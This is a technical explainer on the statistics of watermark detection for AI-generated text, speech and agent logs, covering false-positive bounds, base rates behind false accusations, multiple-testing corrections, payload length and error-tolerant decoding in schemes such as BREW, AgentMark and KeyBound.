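Suppose a developer tests 1,000 unmarked texts and none passes. If the true false-positive rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the test shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Whenever no text passes, the 95% upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of texts tested.

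*TANGO* reports that none of 500 unmarked web texts passed the threshold of 4, and gives an upper bound of 0.74% on the false-positive rate. The rule of three gives 0.6%, but *TANGO* uses a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider. The formula gives a rate of 1 in 32,000, or about 0.003%, for that threshold. The trial is consistent with that rate, but also with one more than 200 times as high.

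The estimated rate is also uncertain when a test produces some false positives. Ten false positives in 1,000 unmarked texts suggest a rate of 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%.

A developer would need to test about three million unmarked texts, without a single false positive, to show by testing alone that the rate is below one in a million. Fernandez and colleagues write that their corrected tests control the rate even below that level. Their million results per setting are too few to establish this directly, especially since they come from 100,000 texts, each tested under ten different keys. The claim also relies on their formula, which has a clear justification and closely matches the measured rates where there are enough false positives to count. This is a good reason to trust the formula at somewhat lower rates, but a much weaker reason to trust a p-value of one in a billion,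 where a small bias in the key or an odd page layout could matter more than anything in the formula.

The bound also applies only to the kind of text tested. A thousand passages from ten novels are not a thousand independent trials, because each novelist has habits of phrasing that may happen to score high under the key.

### From error rates to accusations

Suppose a university tests 10,000 essays, and 5% of them carry the watermark. The detector catches 95% of marked essays and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 475 of the 500 marked essays and 95 of the 9,500 unmarked ones, so one in six flagged essays is unmarked. This share is much higher than the false-positive rate because unmarked essays outnumber marked ones 19 to 1.

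The same calculation works with odds. Before the test, the odds are 19 to 1 against a given essay being marked. A marked essay is 95 times as likely to be flagged as an unmarked one, so a flag changes the odds to 95 to 19, or 5 to 1 in favour.

If only 1% of the essays are marked, the detector produces 95 true accusations and 99 false ones. The false-positive rate affects the result about as much as the share of marked essays does. If 5% are marked and the actual false-positive rate is 2.1%, as *ChainMark* measured before correction, the detector produces 200 false accusations. At the 4.7% that *WoE Wrote It?* found for human text, it produces 447, almost as many as the true ones.

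If 5% of essays are marked, the false-positive rate has to be about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, for no more than one accusation in 100 to be false. That raises the threshold for z from 2.33 to 3.29. Since z grows with the square root of length, the average marked essay needs about twice as many tokens to reach it. The university may want an even lower rate, because 0.05% still means about five false accusations per 10,000 essays. To keep the chance of any false accusation among those 10,000 below 1%, it would need a rate of about one in a million per essay and a threshold of about 4.75. Marked essays would then have to be about four times as long as for a test with a 1% false-positive rate.

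Fernandez and colleagues measured how often marked text passes a strict threshold. They fixed the false-positive rate at 1 in 100,000 and tested replies from a small chat model. With a green-list strength of δ = 2 and a four-token context, only 44% of marked replies passed. With δ = 4, which changes the text more, 88% did. After they replaced 30% of the tokens at random, the pass rate fell from 88% to 14%. With a one-token context, it fell only to 58%. A watermark with a short context therefore survives edits much better, and counting each combination only once allows a short context without a large number of false positives.

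The tolerable false positive rate depends on what happens to flagged text. Someone who filters machine-written pages out of a training set can accept 1%, because losing one human page in a hundred does little harm. For disciplinary cases 1% is too high, at least if the flag is the main evidence. A flag is more defensible as a reason to look at drafts or talk to the student. Some of the 475 correctly flagged students may also have done nothing wrong, for example if they only had their own work translated.

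It also helps to report the score along with the verdict. The figure of one false accusation in six is an average over all flagged essays, but the falsely flagged ones mostly score just above the threshold. If scores for unmarked essays follow the normal curve, fewer than one of the 95 false accusations would have a z-score above 4. Essays scoring 2.4 and 8 are both flagged, but the evidence against the second is far stronger. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark, so its users can't see this difference.

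Companies publish very little about how often their detectors are wrong. Anthropic's help page calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive" and warns that very short passages give no reliable signal. Neither that page nor Anthropic's article on how the mark works gives a threshold or a false-positive rate. OpenAI's figures for textGrain assume a false-positive rate of 1%, as in the essay example. European law sets no maximum error rate. The AI Act says that generated output must be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated", and Tech Policy Press lists its four requirements for the marking technique as effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the accompanying code as voluntary. According to the United Nations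 University, the code's glossary exempts texts under 200 tokens from marking, which excludes the lengths at which detection works worst.

### Many keys, many passages

All these rates are for one test of one text with one key. A verifier who runs several tests and reports the best result has more chances to be fooled. If p is the smallest p-value among M independent tests, the chance of a result at least that good somewhere among them is

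1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

Fernandez and colleagues use this correction when each possible message has its own key. It also applies when a company changes its key every month. After five years, the detector has to try 60 keys on a text of unknown date. If the smallest p-value is 0.001, the corrected value is 0.058. The Bonferroni correction is simpler and slightly stricter. It divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so for an overall rate of 1% with 60 keys, the threshold for each test is about 0.017%.

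Testing for several companies' marks also makes a false positive more likely. A teacher who doesn't know where an essay came from might check it against every provider's detector. With 20 detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, an unmarked essay has an 18% chance of at least one flag. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, writes that verifiers currently have to check each system in turn. The code of practice requires providers to offer an interoperable solution by 2 February 2027, such as a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. An accurate signpost would reduce 20 tests to one, which would make false positives less likely and checking more convenient. In ByteMark, all providers share one key and one detector, so a verifier needs only one test.

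Splitting a document multiplies the tests too. If an editor cuts an unmarked novel into 100 separate passages and tests each at 1%, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Searching for the most suspicious stretch involves far more tests, because a text of 10,000 tokens contains about 50 million stretches. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for any one stretch, or a z-score of about 6.25. This is stricter than necessary, since overlapping stretches share most of their tokens and are far from independent. A verifier can set a more accurate threshold by running the whole search on unmarked documents of similar length and recording the highest score in each.

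The risk of a false positive also accumulates for individual writers. A student who submits 40 unmarked essays over a degree, each tested at a 1% false positive rate, has a 33% chance of at least one false accusation if the results are independent. They may not be, because the key stays the same and people reuse their favourite phrases. If a student's usual phrases happen to score high under the key, that student will get more false positives than average, and a second flagged essay will look like independent evidence even though both flags stem partly from the same coincidence.

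## How does a longer payload change the false-positive rate?

A longer payload can raise the false-positive rate, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on which payloads the verifier accepts and whether the extra payload bits replace check bits or are added to them. If the verifier accepts any valid payload, each one gives unmarked text another way to pass, much as each extra key or passage does.

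### Counting the strings that pass

Suppose the embedder writes R bits into a text and the verifier reads all of them back without error. The payload takes up L of these bits. The embedder calculates the other R − L from the payload, as redundancy that the verifier can use to check the result. Each payload therefore has exactly one valid string of R bits, so 2^L of the 2^R possible strings are valid.

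Unmarked text also yields R bits when the verifier decodes it. They behave roughly like fair coin tosses, because the secret key decides which bit each token stands for, so every string has a probability of 2^(−R). The false-positive rate is this probability times the number of strings the verifier accepts:

- any payload: 2^L × 2^(−R) = 2^(L−R)
- M registered payloads: M × 2^(−R)
- one named payload: 2^(−R)

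With a 128-bit payload and 136 embedded bits, the any-payload rule falsely flags one unmarked text in 256. If the verifier names one payload beforehand, the rate is about 1 in 10⁴¹. If the verifier accepts any payload in a register of a million accounts, it is about 1 in 10³⁵.

| Payload bits (L) | Embedded bits (R) | Any payload | 1,000 registered payloads | One named payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
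| 20 | 28 | 1 in 256 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 64 | 72 | 1 in 256 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻²² |
| 128 | 136 | 1 in 256 | 1.1 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| 64 | 136 | 2.1 × 10⁻²² | 1.1 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| 20 | 136 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| 136 | 136 | 100% | 1.1 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

If the redundancy stays at eight bits, a longer payload doesn't change the any-payload rate but makes the named-payload rate far smaller. If the total stays at 136 bits instead, each extra payload bit doubles the any-payload rate and doesn't change the named-payload rate.

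For a given payload length, the false-positive rate of a register depends on the number of accounts in it. A service with 1,000 accounts could number them with 10 bits, but then nearly every 10-bit string would belong to an account. If it assigns random 28-bit numbers instead, an unmarked text matches an account only about four times in a million, but a marked text has to carry 28 bits.

The smallest numbers in the table give only the probability of a coincidental match. A leaked key or a decoder bug is far more likely than a 1 in 10⁴¹ coincidence, so these numbers should not be taken as real-world false-positive rates.

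### Taking the best of 2^L scores

Some detectors try a separate key for each possible payload instead of checking a string of bits. Fernandez and colleagues' detector scores the text under every key and reports the payload with the lowest p-value. To save time, it derives all the keyed numbers from a single list by rotating it. As with a company's monthly keys, each extra key gives unwatermarked text another chance to pass, so the 2^L keys needed for an L-bit payload multiply the false-positive rate by up to 2^L.

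A presence test needs z = 4.75 for a false-positive rate of one in a million. A 20-bit payload has 1,048,576 candidate payloads, so keeping the same overall rate means limiting each candidate's rate to about 10⁻¹², which requires z = 7.04. Since z grows with the square root of text length, the text must be (7.04/4.75)² ≈ 2.2 times as long. For a green list with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, where every token is an even choice between two words, the average marked text reaches z = 4.75 at about 156 tokens and z = 7.04 at about 342.

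| Payload bits | False-positive rate if the threshold stays at 4.75 | z needed for 1 in a million | Text length relative to a presence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 4.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6.00 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 65% | 7.04 | 2.2 |
| 32 | nearly 100% | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| 128 | nearly 100% | 14.1 | 8.8 |

The second column treats the candidates' scores as independent. The threshold in the third column is safe even if they are not, as long as the p-values are correct. The correction makes detection much harder in short texts, but the extra text it requires grows only about in proportion to the number of payload bits, even though each added bit doubles the number of candidates.

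Scoring 2^64 candidates one by one is infeasible, so many schemes let each token vote on a single payload bit, and the decoder takes the majority for each bit. This finds the best-scoring payload directly, but that payload is still the best of 2^L, so the correction still applies. Suppose a 200-token text carries 20 bits, with ten votes for each. In unmarked text the votes are coin tosses, and the majority side of ten tosses has 6.2 votes on average, so about 125 of the 200 tokens agree with whatever payload the decoder returns. This gives an apparent z of 3.5. With 40 bits and five votes each, the average unmarked text reaches z = 5.3 and would pass a threshold of 4.75.

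In *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, Fu and Russell (2025) explain that the number of users affects the false-positive rate because the same score is used both to detect the mark and to identify the user. They separate these tasks by using a hash of the preceding tokens to assign each position either to a presence mark, which is the same for all users, or to the user's own mark. The verifier tests only the presence mark, so the number of users no longer affects the false-positive rate.

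Dividing the tokens between the presence mark and the user's mark leaves fewer for each. If half the positions carry the presence mark, the text must be twice as long for the same presence test. This factor of 2 is close to the table's 2.2 for a 20-bit payload and much smaller than its 4.9 for 64 bits. The user's mark still needs its own strict threshold, because otherwise the verifier could correctly detect a marked text but blame the wrong account.

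With the correction in place, adding users leads to more missed identifications. Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with 100 marked texts each, averaging 149 tokens, and then added identifiers with no texts. They kept the overall false-positive rate at one in a million. With green lists, the share of texts traced to the right user fell from 69% with ten users to 55% with 10,000. With Gumbel sampling, it fell from 61% to 46%. They saw no text traced to the wrong user at that threshold.

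### Decoders that always return a payload

Papers on payloads usually report the match rate, the share of marked texts from which the decoder recovers the whole payload. In *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text*, Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report a match rate of 97.6% for 20 bits in 200 tokens, compared with 49.2% for MPAC, an earlier scheme by Yoo and colleagues. Qu and colleagues also prove that their mark survives changes within an edit distance of 17 per paragraph on average.

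Both results are match rates, which are calculated only from marked text, so the false-positive rate could be 100% or one in a million with the same 97.6% match rate. Suppose 500 of the university's 10,000 essays are marked. A decoder with this match rate recovers the right payload from 488 of them. If it always returns 20 bits, it also returns a payload for each of the 9,500 unmarked essays. If the provider has issued every possible payload, all 9,500 match somebody's account. If it has issued 1,000 at random, about nine do. If the university names one account in advance, the expected number of unmarked essays that match it is 0.009.

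Kim, Kim and colleagues, whose own scheme is called BREW, ran such decoders on unmarked text in *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (ICML, 2026). They used 200-token passages and the small language model OPT-1.3B, and replaced 10% of the words with synonyms without changing the number of tokens.

| Scheme | Marked texts accepted | Unmarked texts accepted |
|---|---|---|
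| Qu and colleagues | 97% | 92.5% |
| MPAC | 100% | 50% |
| BREW | 96.5% | 2% |

The scheme of Qu and colleagues uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the decoder can repair wrong bits. The decoder replaces the bits it reads with the nearest valid string, called a codeword. Random bits from an unmarked page usually have a nearest codeword too, so the decoder returns a valid payload for them as well.

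Kim and colleagues also added a rejection threshold to the scheme of Qu and colleagues, and found that it then did little better than guessing. The mark itself should still be detectable. If 200 tokens are enough to recover 20 bits almost every time, the votes for those bits must be far more lopsided than in unmarked text, and a score that measured this should separate marked from unmarked text. The 92.5% results mainly from accepting any payload.

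### How BREW checks a payload

BREW repeats a short payload in separate blocks. By default a block has 31 tokens, each standing for one bit, and carries six payload bits. The decoder forgives up to seven wrong bits per block. A 200-token text holds six whole blocks, and detection has two stages:

1. The verifier decodes every block separately and takes the payload that comes up most often.
2. From the key and this payload, the verifier works out the codeword that each block ought to contain, which differs from block to block. It then counts the blocks that match.

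Six payload bits give 64 possible codewords, so a random block is 64 times as likely to come close enough to some codeword (10.6%) as to one designated codeword (0.17%). Over six blocks, the chance of at least one match is 49% if any codeword counts and 1% if only the designated ones count. On text without edits, Kim and colleagues measured false-positive rates of about 50% for a detector that accepts any codeword and 1.1% to 1.3% for BREW.

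These measurements support the arithmetic but raise a doubt about the two-stage procedure. BREW's default setting accepts a text if a single block matches. If one block of an unmarked text happens to decode, its payload can win the stage 1 vote with one vote, and the same block then matches that payload's codeword in stage 2. Because this check is circular, about 49% of unmarked texts should pass. The measured rate is about 1%, as expected if the verifier knew the payload before the test. The published false-positive rates therefore seem to apply to a named-payload rule, and a verifier who has to discover the payload from the text should not rely on them.

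Kim and colleagues prove a bound for this blind case that multiplies the false-positive rate by 2^k for a k-bit payload. They describe this factor as negligible for typical settings, and it is when many blocks have to match. But when only one block in six has to match, it turns a 1% false-positive rate into a bound of 64%, which is too high to be useful.

Requiring two matching blocks prevents most false positives, because two blocks of an unmarked text rarely decode to the same payload. By the same arithmetic, about 0.3% of unmarked texts would pass, even if the verifier doesn't know the payload. Kim and colleagues tested a two-block version on edited text and measured false-positive rates between 0% and 1.5%. However, requiring two blocks also misses more marked text. When synonyms increased the number of tokens, the detection rate was 81.5% with one block and 55% with two.

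Synonyms that add tokens are harder to handle because they shift later blocks out of alignment. BREW therefore tries 11 alignments, which gives unmarked text 11 chances to match. In that test its false-positive rate was 11%, close to the 10% expected from 66 attempts at 0.17% each.

BREW's main result also depends on a very strong watermark, with δ = 6. At that strength, the text's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, fell to 10.2, from 31.8 without a watermark. With δ = 2 the score was 27.8, but detection under the same synonym attack was only 63%. The 2% false-positive rate is also uncertain. All the rates in that experiment are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 unmarked texts per setting, and four false positives in 200 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 5%.

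The successor, which Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *CORE-BREW*, describe, makes every marked token equally reliable. With a fixed bias, a token lands on the intended list more often in some contexts than in others. CORE-BREW chooses a new bias at each step,

δ_t = ln(p\*/(1 − p\*)) − ln(m/(1 − m))

where m is the probability that the model already gives to the intended list and p\* is the target. If m is 30% and the target is 80%, the bias is 2.23. Where the model has almost no choice, the embedder skips the token, and the verifier then gives it no weight. To know which tokens those were, the verifier needs the language model as well as the key.

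The verifier has a measure of each bit's reliability, so it can try flipping the least reliable bits and decoding again. This recovers some damaged blocks that BREW would reject, but it also gives unmarked text more chances to pass. BREW's false-positive calculation therefore no longer applies, and Kim, Kim and Kim analyse the new rule separately. They report that detection generally improves and that few unmarked texts pass.

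### Evidence for each bit

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, object to match rates for the same reason: most texts a verifier checks are not marked. They note that designers can add error-detecting bits to existing schemes, but that these bits reduce the capacity left for the payload. A 20-bit scheme could reserve eight bits for checking, leaving a 12-bit payload and an any-payload false-positive rate of 1 in 256.

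Binomial encoding uses every token to encode the whole payload, instead of assigning each token to one bit. At every step, the key splits the vocabulary in two once for each bit, so a 64-bit payload produces 64 independent splits. A token's score is the number of splits in which it falls on the side that matches the payload, and the embedder favours tokens with high scores. To decode, the verifier counts each token as a vote on every bit and takes the majority for each bit.

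The advantage is greatest when the model has many words to choose from. If a token serves only one bit, further candidates add nothing once one plausible word matches that bit. With 64 splits and ten plausible words, the best word will typically match about 38 bits and the worst about 26, and a longer list would contain a better one. The embedder also tracks which bits are behind in the vote and favours tokens that add votes for their correct values. Gloaguen and colleagues report that the scheme recovers whole payloads of up to 64 bits more accurately than eight earlier schemes.

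Testing each bit separately helps control the false-positive rate. In unmarked text the votes on a bit should split like coin tosses, so in a 200-token text a bit is significant at the 1% level if at least 119 tokens vote the same way. A verifier may then be able to read part of a damaged payload and know which bits to trust.

The false-positive rate again depends on whether the verifier chooses the bits in advance or searches for significant ones. If the verifier tests 64 bits at 1% each, an unmarked text has up to a 47% chance of producing at least one significant bit. If the bits are independent, the chance that ten bits chosen in advance are all significant is about 10⁻²⁰, while the chance that at least ten of the 64 are significant is about 10⁻⁹. Gloaguen and colleagues provide a separate test for whether a text is marked at all, which combines the evidence from all the bits.

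StealthInk, by Jiang and colleagues, addresses text quality instead. Gloaguen and colleagues describe it as combining MPAC's method of assigning tokens to bits with DiPmark, a distortion-free watermark. The watermark should therefore be harder to notice without the key, but reducing distortion doesn't by itself change how many payloads an unmarked text could match.

### How many bits a text can hold

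Embedding more bits protects better against false positives, but a text's entropy limits how many it can hold. *QuantileMark* (2026) proves that a token the model had a 50% chance of choosing can give the verifier at most one bit of information about the payload. In general, the limit for a token of probability p is −log₂ p bits.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, work out what this means for whole texts. They consider distortion-free watermarks and a verifier who knows the model's probabilities and all the keys. For long payloads, the number of tokens needed to recover L bits approaches

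L log 2 / h

where log is the natural logarithm and h is the model's entropy per token in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). They measured h at 3.80 for GPT-2, an old and small model, and 2.34 for the newer Qwen2.5-0.5B. A 20-bit payload would then need only four to six tokens, and a 128-bit payload 23 to 38.

Their proof uses an idealised scheme in which the key completely determines the text. The verifier looks for a key that reproduces the text token for token. For a false-positive rate of f with N keys, it accepts a match only if the model's probability of producing that text was below f/N. This takes about

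(log N + log(1/f)) / h

tokens, so payload bits and protection against false positives draw on the same supply of entropy. One in a million corresponds to about 20 bits. A 20-bit payload with that false-positive rate therefore needs 40 bits' worth of text, twice as much as a presence test with the same rate. The calculation with z-scores gave almost the same factor, 2.2.

Changing a single word defeats this idealised scheme. Li and colleagues leave open whether a mark that survives editing can come as close to the limit.

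They also measured an ordinary green-list watermark on GPT-2, with one key per user, γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. Detection power levelled off by about 28 tokens, regardless of the number of users. Picking the right user half the time took 16 tokens with 256 users and 61 with 268 million, or about 2.3 more tokens each time the number of users doubled. The theoretical limit for GPT-2 is 0.18 tokens per doubling. With many users, the verifier can therefore tell that a text of a certain length is marked but not which user it came from.

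Most practical verifiers use only the text and the key. They don't have the alternatives to each word the model chose, so they can recover much less information. *ArcMark* (2026) calculates the capacity when every token is an even choice between two words from a very large vocabulary. Each choice has one bit of entropy, but only about 0.28 bits per token can reach the verifier. At that rate, a 20-bit payload needs at least 72 tokens.

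Published results are much closer to this second limit. *WeaveMark* (2026) reports the highest match rates among the schemes it compares for payloads of 12 to 64 bits. At 64 bits and 500 tokens, its scheme recovers 89.3% of payloads, compared with 16.7% for the next best scheme.

| Scheme | Payload bits | Tokens used | Match rate | Limit with the model known (h = 2.34) | Limit for even choices, model unknown |
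|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | 20 | 200 | 97.6% | 6 tokens | 72 tokens |
| WeaveMark | 32 | 200 | 89.4% | 10 tokens | 115 tokens |
| WeaveMark | 48 | 400 | 92.8% | 15 tokens | 173 tokens |
| WeaveMark | 64 | 500 | 89.3% | 19 tokens | 230 tokens |

The comparison is rough, because the experiments used other models and real text mixes free choices with forced ones, but it suggests that better codes alone will not shorten the texts very much. The texts are already within a factor of three of the limit for even choices, and a large improvement would probably require a verifier that knows the model's probabilities. As with presence tests, decoding a payload is harder when the model has less entropy. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) found that existing schemes decoded payload bits much less accurately on Gemma2-9B than on LLaMA3-8B, and traced the difference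 to Gemma's lower entropy.

These are again match rates on marked text, and none of the token counts includes the extra tokens needed to limit false positives. For a 20-bit payload under an any-payload rule, keeping the false-positive rate to one in a million raises the limit for even choices from 72 tokens to about 143.

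## What do redundancy and tolerance for errors change?

The false-positive rates for payloads were based on the assumption that the verifier reads every embedded bit correctly. In practice, some bits go missing and others are read incorrectly. To allow for this, the embedder can add redundancy and the verifier can tolerate a few errors. Redundancy can lower the false-positive rate, but tolerating errors always raises it.

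A bit is lost if the verifier can see that it is missing, for example because a numbered log skips from step 6 to step 8. A wrong bit is harder to deal with because the verifier reads a 1 where the embedder wanted a 0 and can't tell that the bit is wrong. An edit can cause this, and so can the model when it has so little choice that it picks a token from the wrong list.

In BREW's code, any two valid 31-bit strings differ in at least 15 places. If 14 bits are missing, at least one of the remaining bits still distinguishes the right string from any other, so the verifier can always recover the missing bits. It can always correct up to seven wrong bits, but after eight errors, the string it reads may be closer to a different valid string than to the original.

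### Random linear coding

*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) hides bits in an agent's choice of next action, such as which tool to call. The verifier may receive a log with steps missing, so AgentMark uses random linear coding to handle lost bits.

Each embedded bit is the parity of a subset of the payload bits, which is 1 if the subset contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The key and the context of the step determine the subset, so the verifier can work out which subset was used for each embedded bit. Every bit it reads then gives one equation about the payload.

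Suppose the payload is 101 and the agent takes five steps, with one embedded bit in each:

1. The key selects payload bits 1 and 2, whose parity is 1.
2. It selects bits 2 and 3, whose parity is 1.
3. It selects all three bits, whose parity is 0.
4. It selects bits 1 and 3, whose parity is 0.
5. It selects bit 2 alone, which is 0.

The subsets in steps 1 and 3 differ only by payload bit 3, and their parities differ, so bit 3 is 1. Step 2 then shows that bit 2 is 0, and step 1 shows that bit 1 is 1. These three equations recover the payload, and the verifier uses the two surplus equations as a check. Bits 1 and 3 should have parity 0 and bit 2 should be 0, and the log matches both.

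The verifier can recover the payload if any one step is missing. With two steps missing, it can still do so for eight of the ten possible pairs. One exception is the loss of steps 3 and 5. The equation from step 4 follows from those from steps 1 and 2, so the three remaining steps give only two independent equations.

An unmarked log gives five random bits. The first three always produce some payload, and each of the other two agrees with that payload half the time. One unmarked log in four therefore passes a rule that accepts any payload, but only one in 32 passes a rule that requires a named payload, because all five bits have to match.

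With k surplus equations, random bits pass with a probability of about 2^(−k), and the verifier can recover the payload of a genuine log with a probability of at least 1 − 2^(−k). Eight surplus equations therefore reduce both the false positive rate and the recovery failure rate to about 1 in 256.

Lost steps reduce this surplus. A 128-bit payload with 136 embedded bits has eight surplus equations. If six of those bits are missing, only two surplus equations remain and about 22% of unmarked logs pass. With fewer than 128 bits, some payload will fit almost any log. The verifier must therefore count the surplus in the log it received and give no verdict if the surplus is too small.

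A verifier checking for a named payload needs far fewer bits than one recovering an unknown payload, because it can calculate what each surviving bit should be and compare. Twenty surviving bits are far too few to recover a 128-bit payload, but random bits would match all twenty only about once in a million times.

### Testing the check on random bits and wrong keys

Huang and colleagues measured the false-positive rate with a 128-bit payload and between 0 and 16 surplus equations, with 1,000 trials per setting. They accepted a log if any payload satisfied all its equations. They built the equations from 281 logs of agents on ToolBench, a benchmark for using software tools, to make them realistic. They simulated unmarked logs by filling in random bits. In a second test, they generated the equations with the wrong key.

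| Surplus equations | Expected if the equations are random | Unmarked logs accepted | Accepted with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| 2 | 22% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 0.39% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 14 or more | 0.006% or less | 0 | 0 |

With no surplus, there are 128 equations in 128 unknowns, and about 61% of logs pass. The rest fail because random equations are often redundant. All 128 are independent (the binary coefficient matrix is invertible) only about 29% of the time, and then every log passes. About 58% of the time, one equation follows from the others, and a random bit agrees with it half the time, so half of logs pass. About 13% of the time, two equations are redundant, and a quarter of logs pass. These cases contribute 28.9%, 28.9% and 3.2%, which add up to 61%.

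A wrong key gives nearly the same rates as random bits because its equations are unrelated to the ones the embedder used. These rates are for a single wrong key, and an attacker may be able to try many.

The results agree well with the algebra, but the 0.006% figure for 14 surplus equations comes from the calculation, because 1,000 clean trials can't establish a rate that low.

Random bits may also be easier to reject than the logs of real unmarked agents. In Huang and colleagues' simulation of social media, the agent's three most recent behaviours form the context that determines each equation. An agent that keeps liking posts will repeat the same context and therefore the same equation, probably often with the same bit. These repeated equations agree whether or not the log is marked, whereas with random bits they would disagree half the time. The verifier could avoid the problem by counting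 each context only once, as Fernandez and colleagues do for repeated phrases in text.

Collecting a large surplus also takes many tasks. AgentMark embedded an average of 4.9 bits per task on ToolBench, so 136 bits would take about 28 tasks. Even an 8-bit payload with eight surplus bits would take more than three.

### One wrong bit

The consistency check does not tolerate wrong bits. In the toy example, suppose an error changes the bit in step 1 from 1 to 0. The first three equations then give the payload 110, which contradicts steps 4 and 5, so the verifier rejects a genuine log. With eight surplus equations, the verifier would reject more than 99% of genuine logs that contain a single wrong bit. If each of 136 bits has a 1% chance of being wrong, only about a quarter of genuine logs have no errors.

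In AgentMark, the verifier can read wrong bits when the log contains a paraphrase of what the agent saw. The verifier uses that context to reproduce the embedder's random numbers, so different wording produces different numbers.

Two errors can be worse than one. If the bits in steps 3 and 5 are both wrong, all five equations are consistent again, but their solution is the payload 010. The verifier then accepts the log and attributes it to the wrong account.

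A verifier can tolerate wrong bits by accepting a payload that satisfies nearly all the equations. Checking a given payload is easy, because the verifier only has to count the mismatches. Finding the best of 2^128 payloads is much harder when the equations are random, which is one reason schemes designed to tolerate wrong bits usually use codes with more structure.

### The price of forgiving errors

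Suppose the verifier expects a particular string of n bits and forgives up to ρ wrong ones. For n = 16 and ρ = 2, it accepts the exact string, 16 strings with one wrong bit and 120 with two. That makes 137 of the 65,536 possible strings. In general, random bits pass with probability

2^(−n) × Σ C(n, i), for i from 0 to ρ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits are wrong. Under an any-payload rule with L payload bits, there are 2^L strings to come close to, so the rate is up to 2^L times higher. It is exactly that much higher if no string is within ρ errors of two different payloads. BREW's rates for a single block come from the same formula with n = 31, ρ = 7 and L = 6.

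| Embedded bits (n) | Wrong bits forgiven (ρ) | One named payload | Any 8-bit payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 14.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 2 | 0.21% | up to 54% |
| 32 | 2 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | up to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 32 | 4 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | up to 0.25% |
| 64 | 8 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | up to 7.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

A longer string gives far fewer false positives when the tolerated share of errors stays the same. Two errors in 16 bits, four in 32 and eight in 64 are all one in eight, but the false-positive rate for a named payload falls from 0.21% at 16 bits to less than one in a billion at 64.

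Kim and colleagues tested this with three codes for BREW, each of which tolerates errors in 20% to 24% of the bits. They used 200-token texts and replaced 5% or 10% of the words with synonyms that added tokens. The detector tried 11 alignments and accepted a text if any block matched. The expected rates in the table come from applying the formula to every block and alignment, for a payload fixed in advance.

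| Bits per block | Wrong bits forgiven | Expected false positives | Measured false positives (5% / 10% replaced) | Marked texts accepted (5% / 10% replaced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 92% | 94.5% / 93% | 99% / 100% |
| 31 | 7 | 10% | 8.5% / 11% | 93% / 71% |
| 63 | 15 | 0.06% | 0% / 0.5% | 71% / 30.5% |

The 15-bit code accepts nearly all marked texts, but also nearly all unmarked ones, so it is almost useless. The 63-bit code has few false positives but misses most marked texts once 10% of the words have changed. A longer block is more likely to contain an added token, which puts the rest of the block out of alignment. A 200-token text also holds only three 63-bit blocks, compared with 13 15-bit ones, so there are fewer chances to find an undamaged block.

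### KeyBound's 16 bits

*KeyBound* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a named-payload rule to speech. Its watermark puts a 16-bit payload, scrambled with a key, into each one-second clip. Anyone can test whether the watermark is present, but only a key holder can read the payload. The verifier attributes a clip to an owner only if the presence score is high enough and at least 14 of the 16 bits match that owner's registered payload.

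With a wrong key, the 16 bits should behave like coin tosses, so the clip passes with a probability of at most 137 in 65,536, or about 1 in 480. The presence test can only reduce this probability, and may not reduce it by much on distorted audio. Its threshold passed 0.7% of clean unmarked clips but 80% of unmarked clips with heavy added noise, so the payload check provides nearly all the protection for noisy audio.

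The bound assumes a single recording and a key that looks random to the attacker. Zhu and colleagues found that wrong keys recovered 50% of the bits on average, as expected, but that average doesn't determine how often 14 of 16 bits match for a particular owner. If noisy recordings tend to produce similar bits before unscrambling, an owner with an unlucky combination of key and payload could get many false matches while most owners get none.

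Allowing two wrong bits out of 16 can let the verifier accept many more genuine clips. After denoising, KeyBound read 98.3% of the bits correctly. If errors were independent, about 76% of clips would have all 16 bits right, but with two errors allowed, the verifier accepted 97.3%. After Griffin-Lim, a method that rebuilds a recording from its spectrogram, it accepted only 20% because just 70% of the bits were right. Accepting most of those clips would require allowing about five errors, which would raise the wrong-key bound from 0.21% to 10.5%.

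Zhu and colleagues also tested payloads of 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits. The 8- and 16-bit payloads were recovered intact, both from clean audio and after denoising. Accuracy fell to 72% with 32 bits and 64% with 64 bits, and further training did not help.

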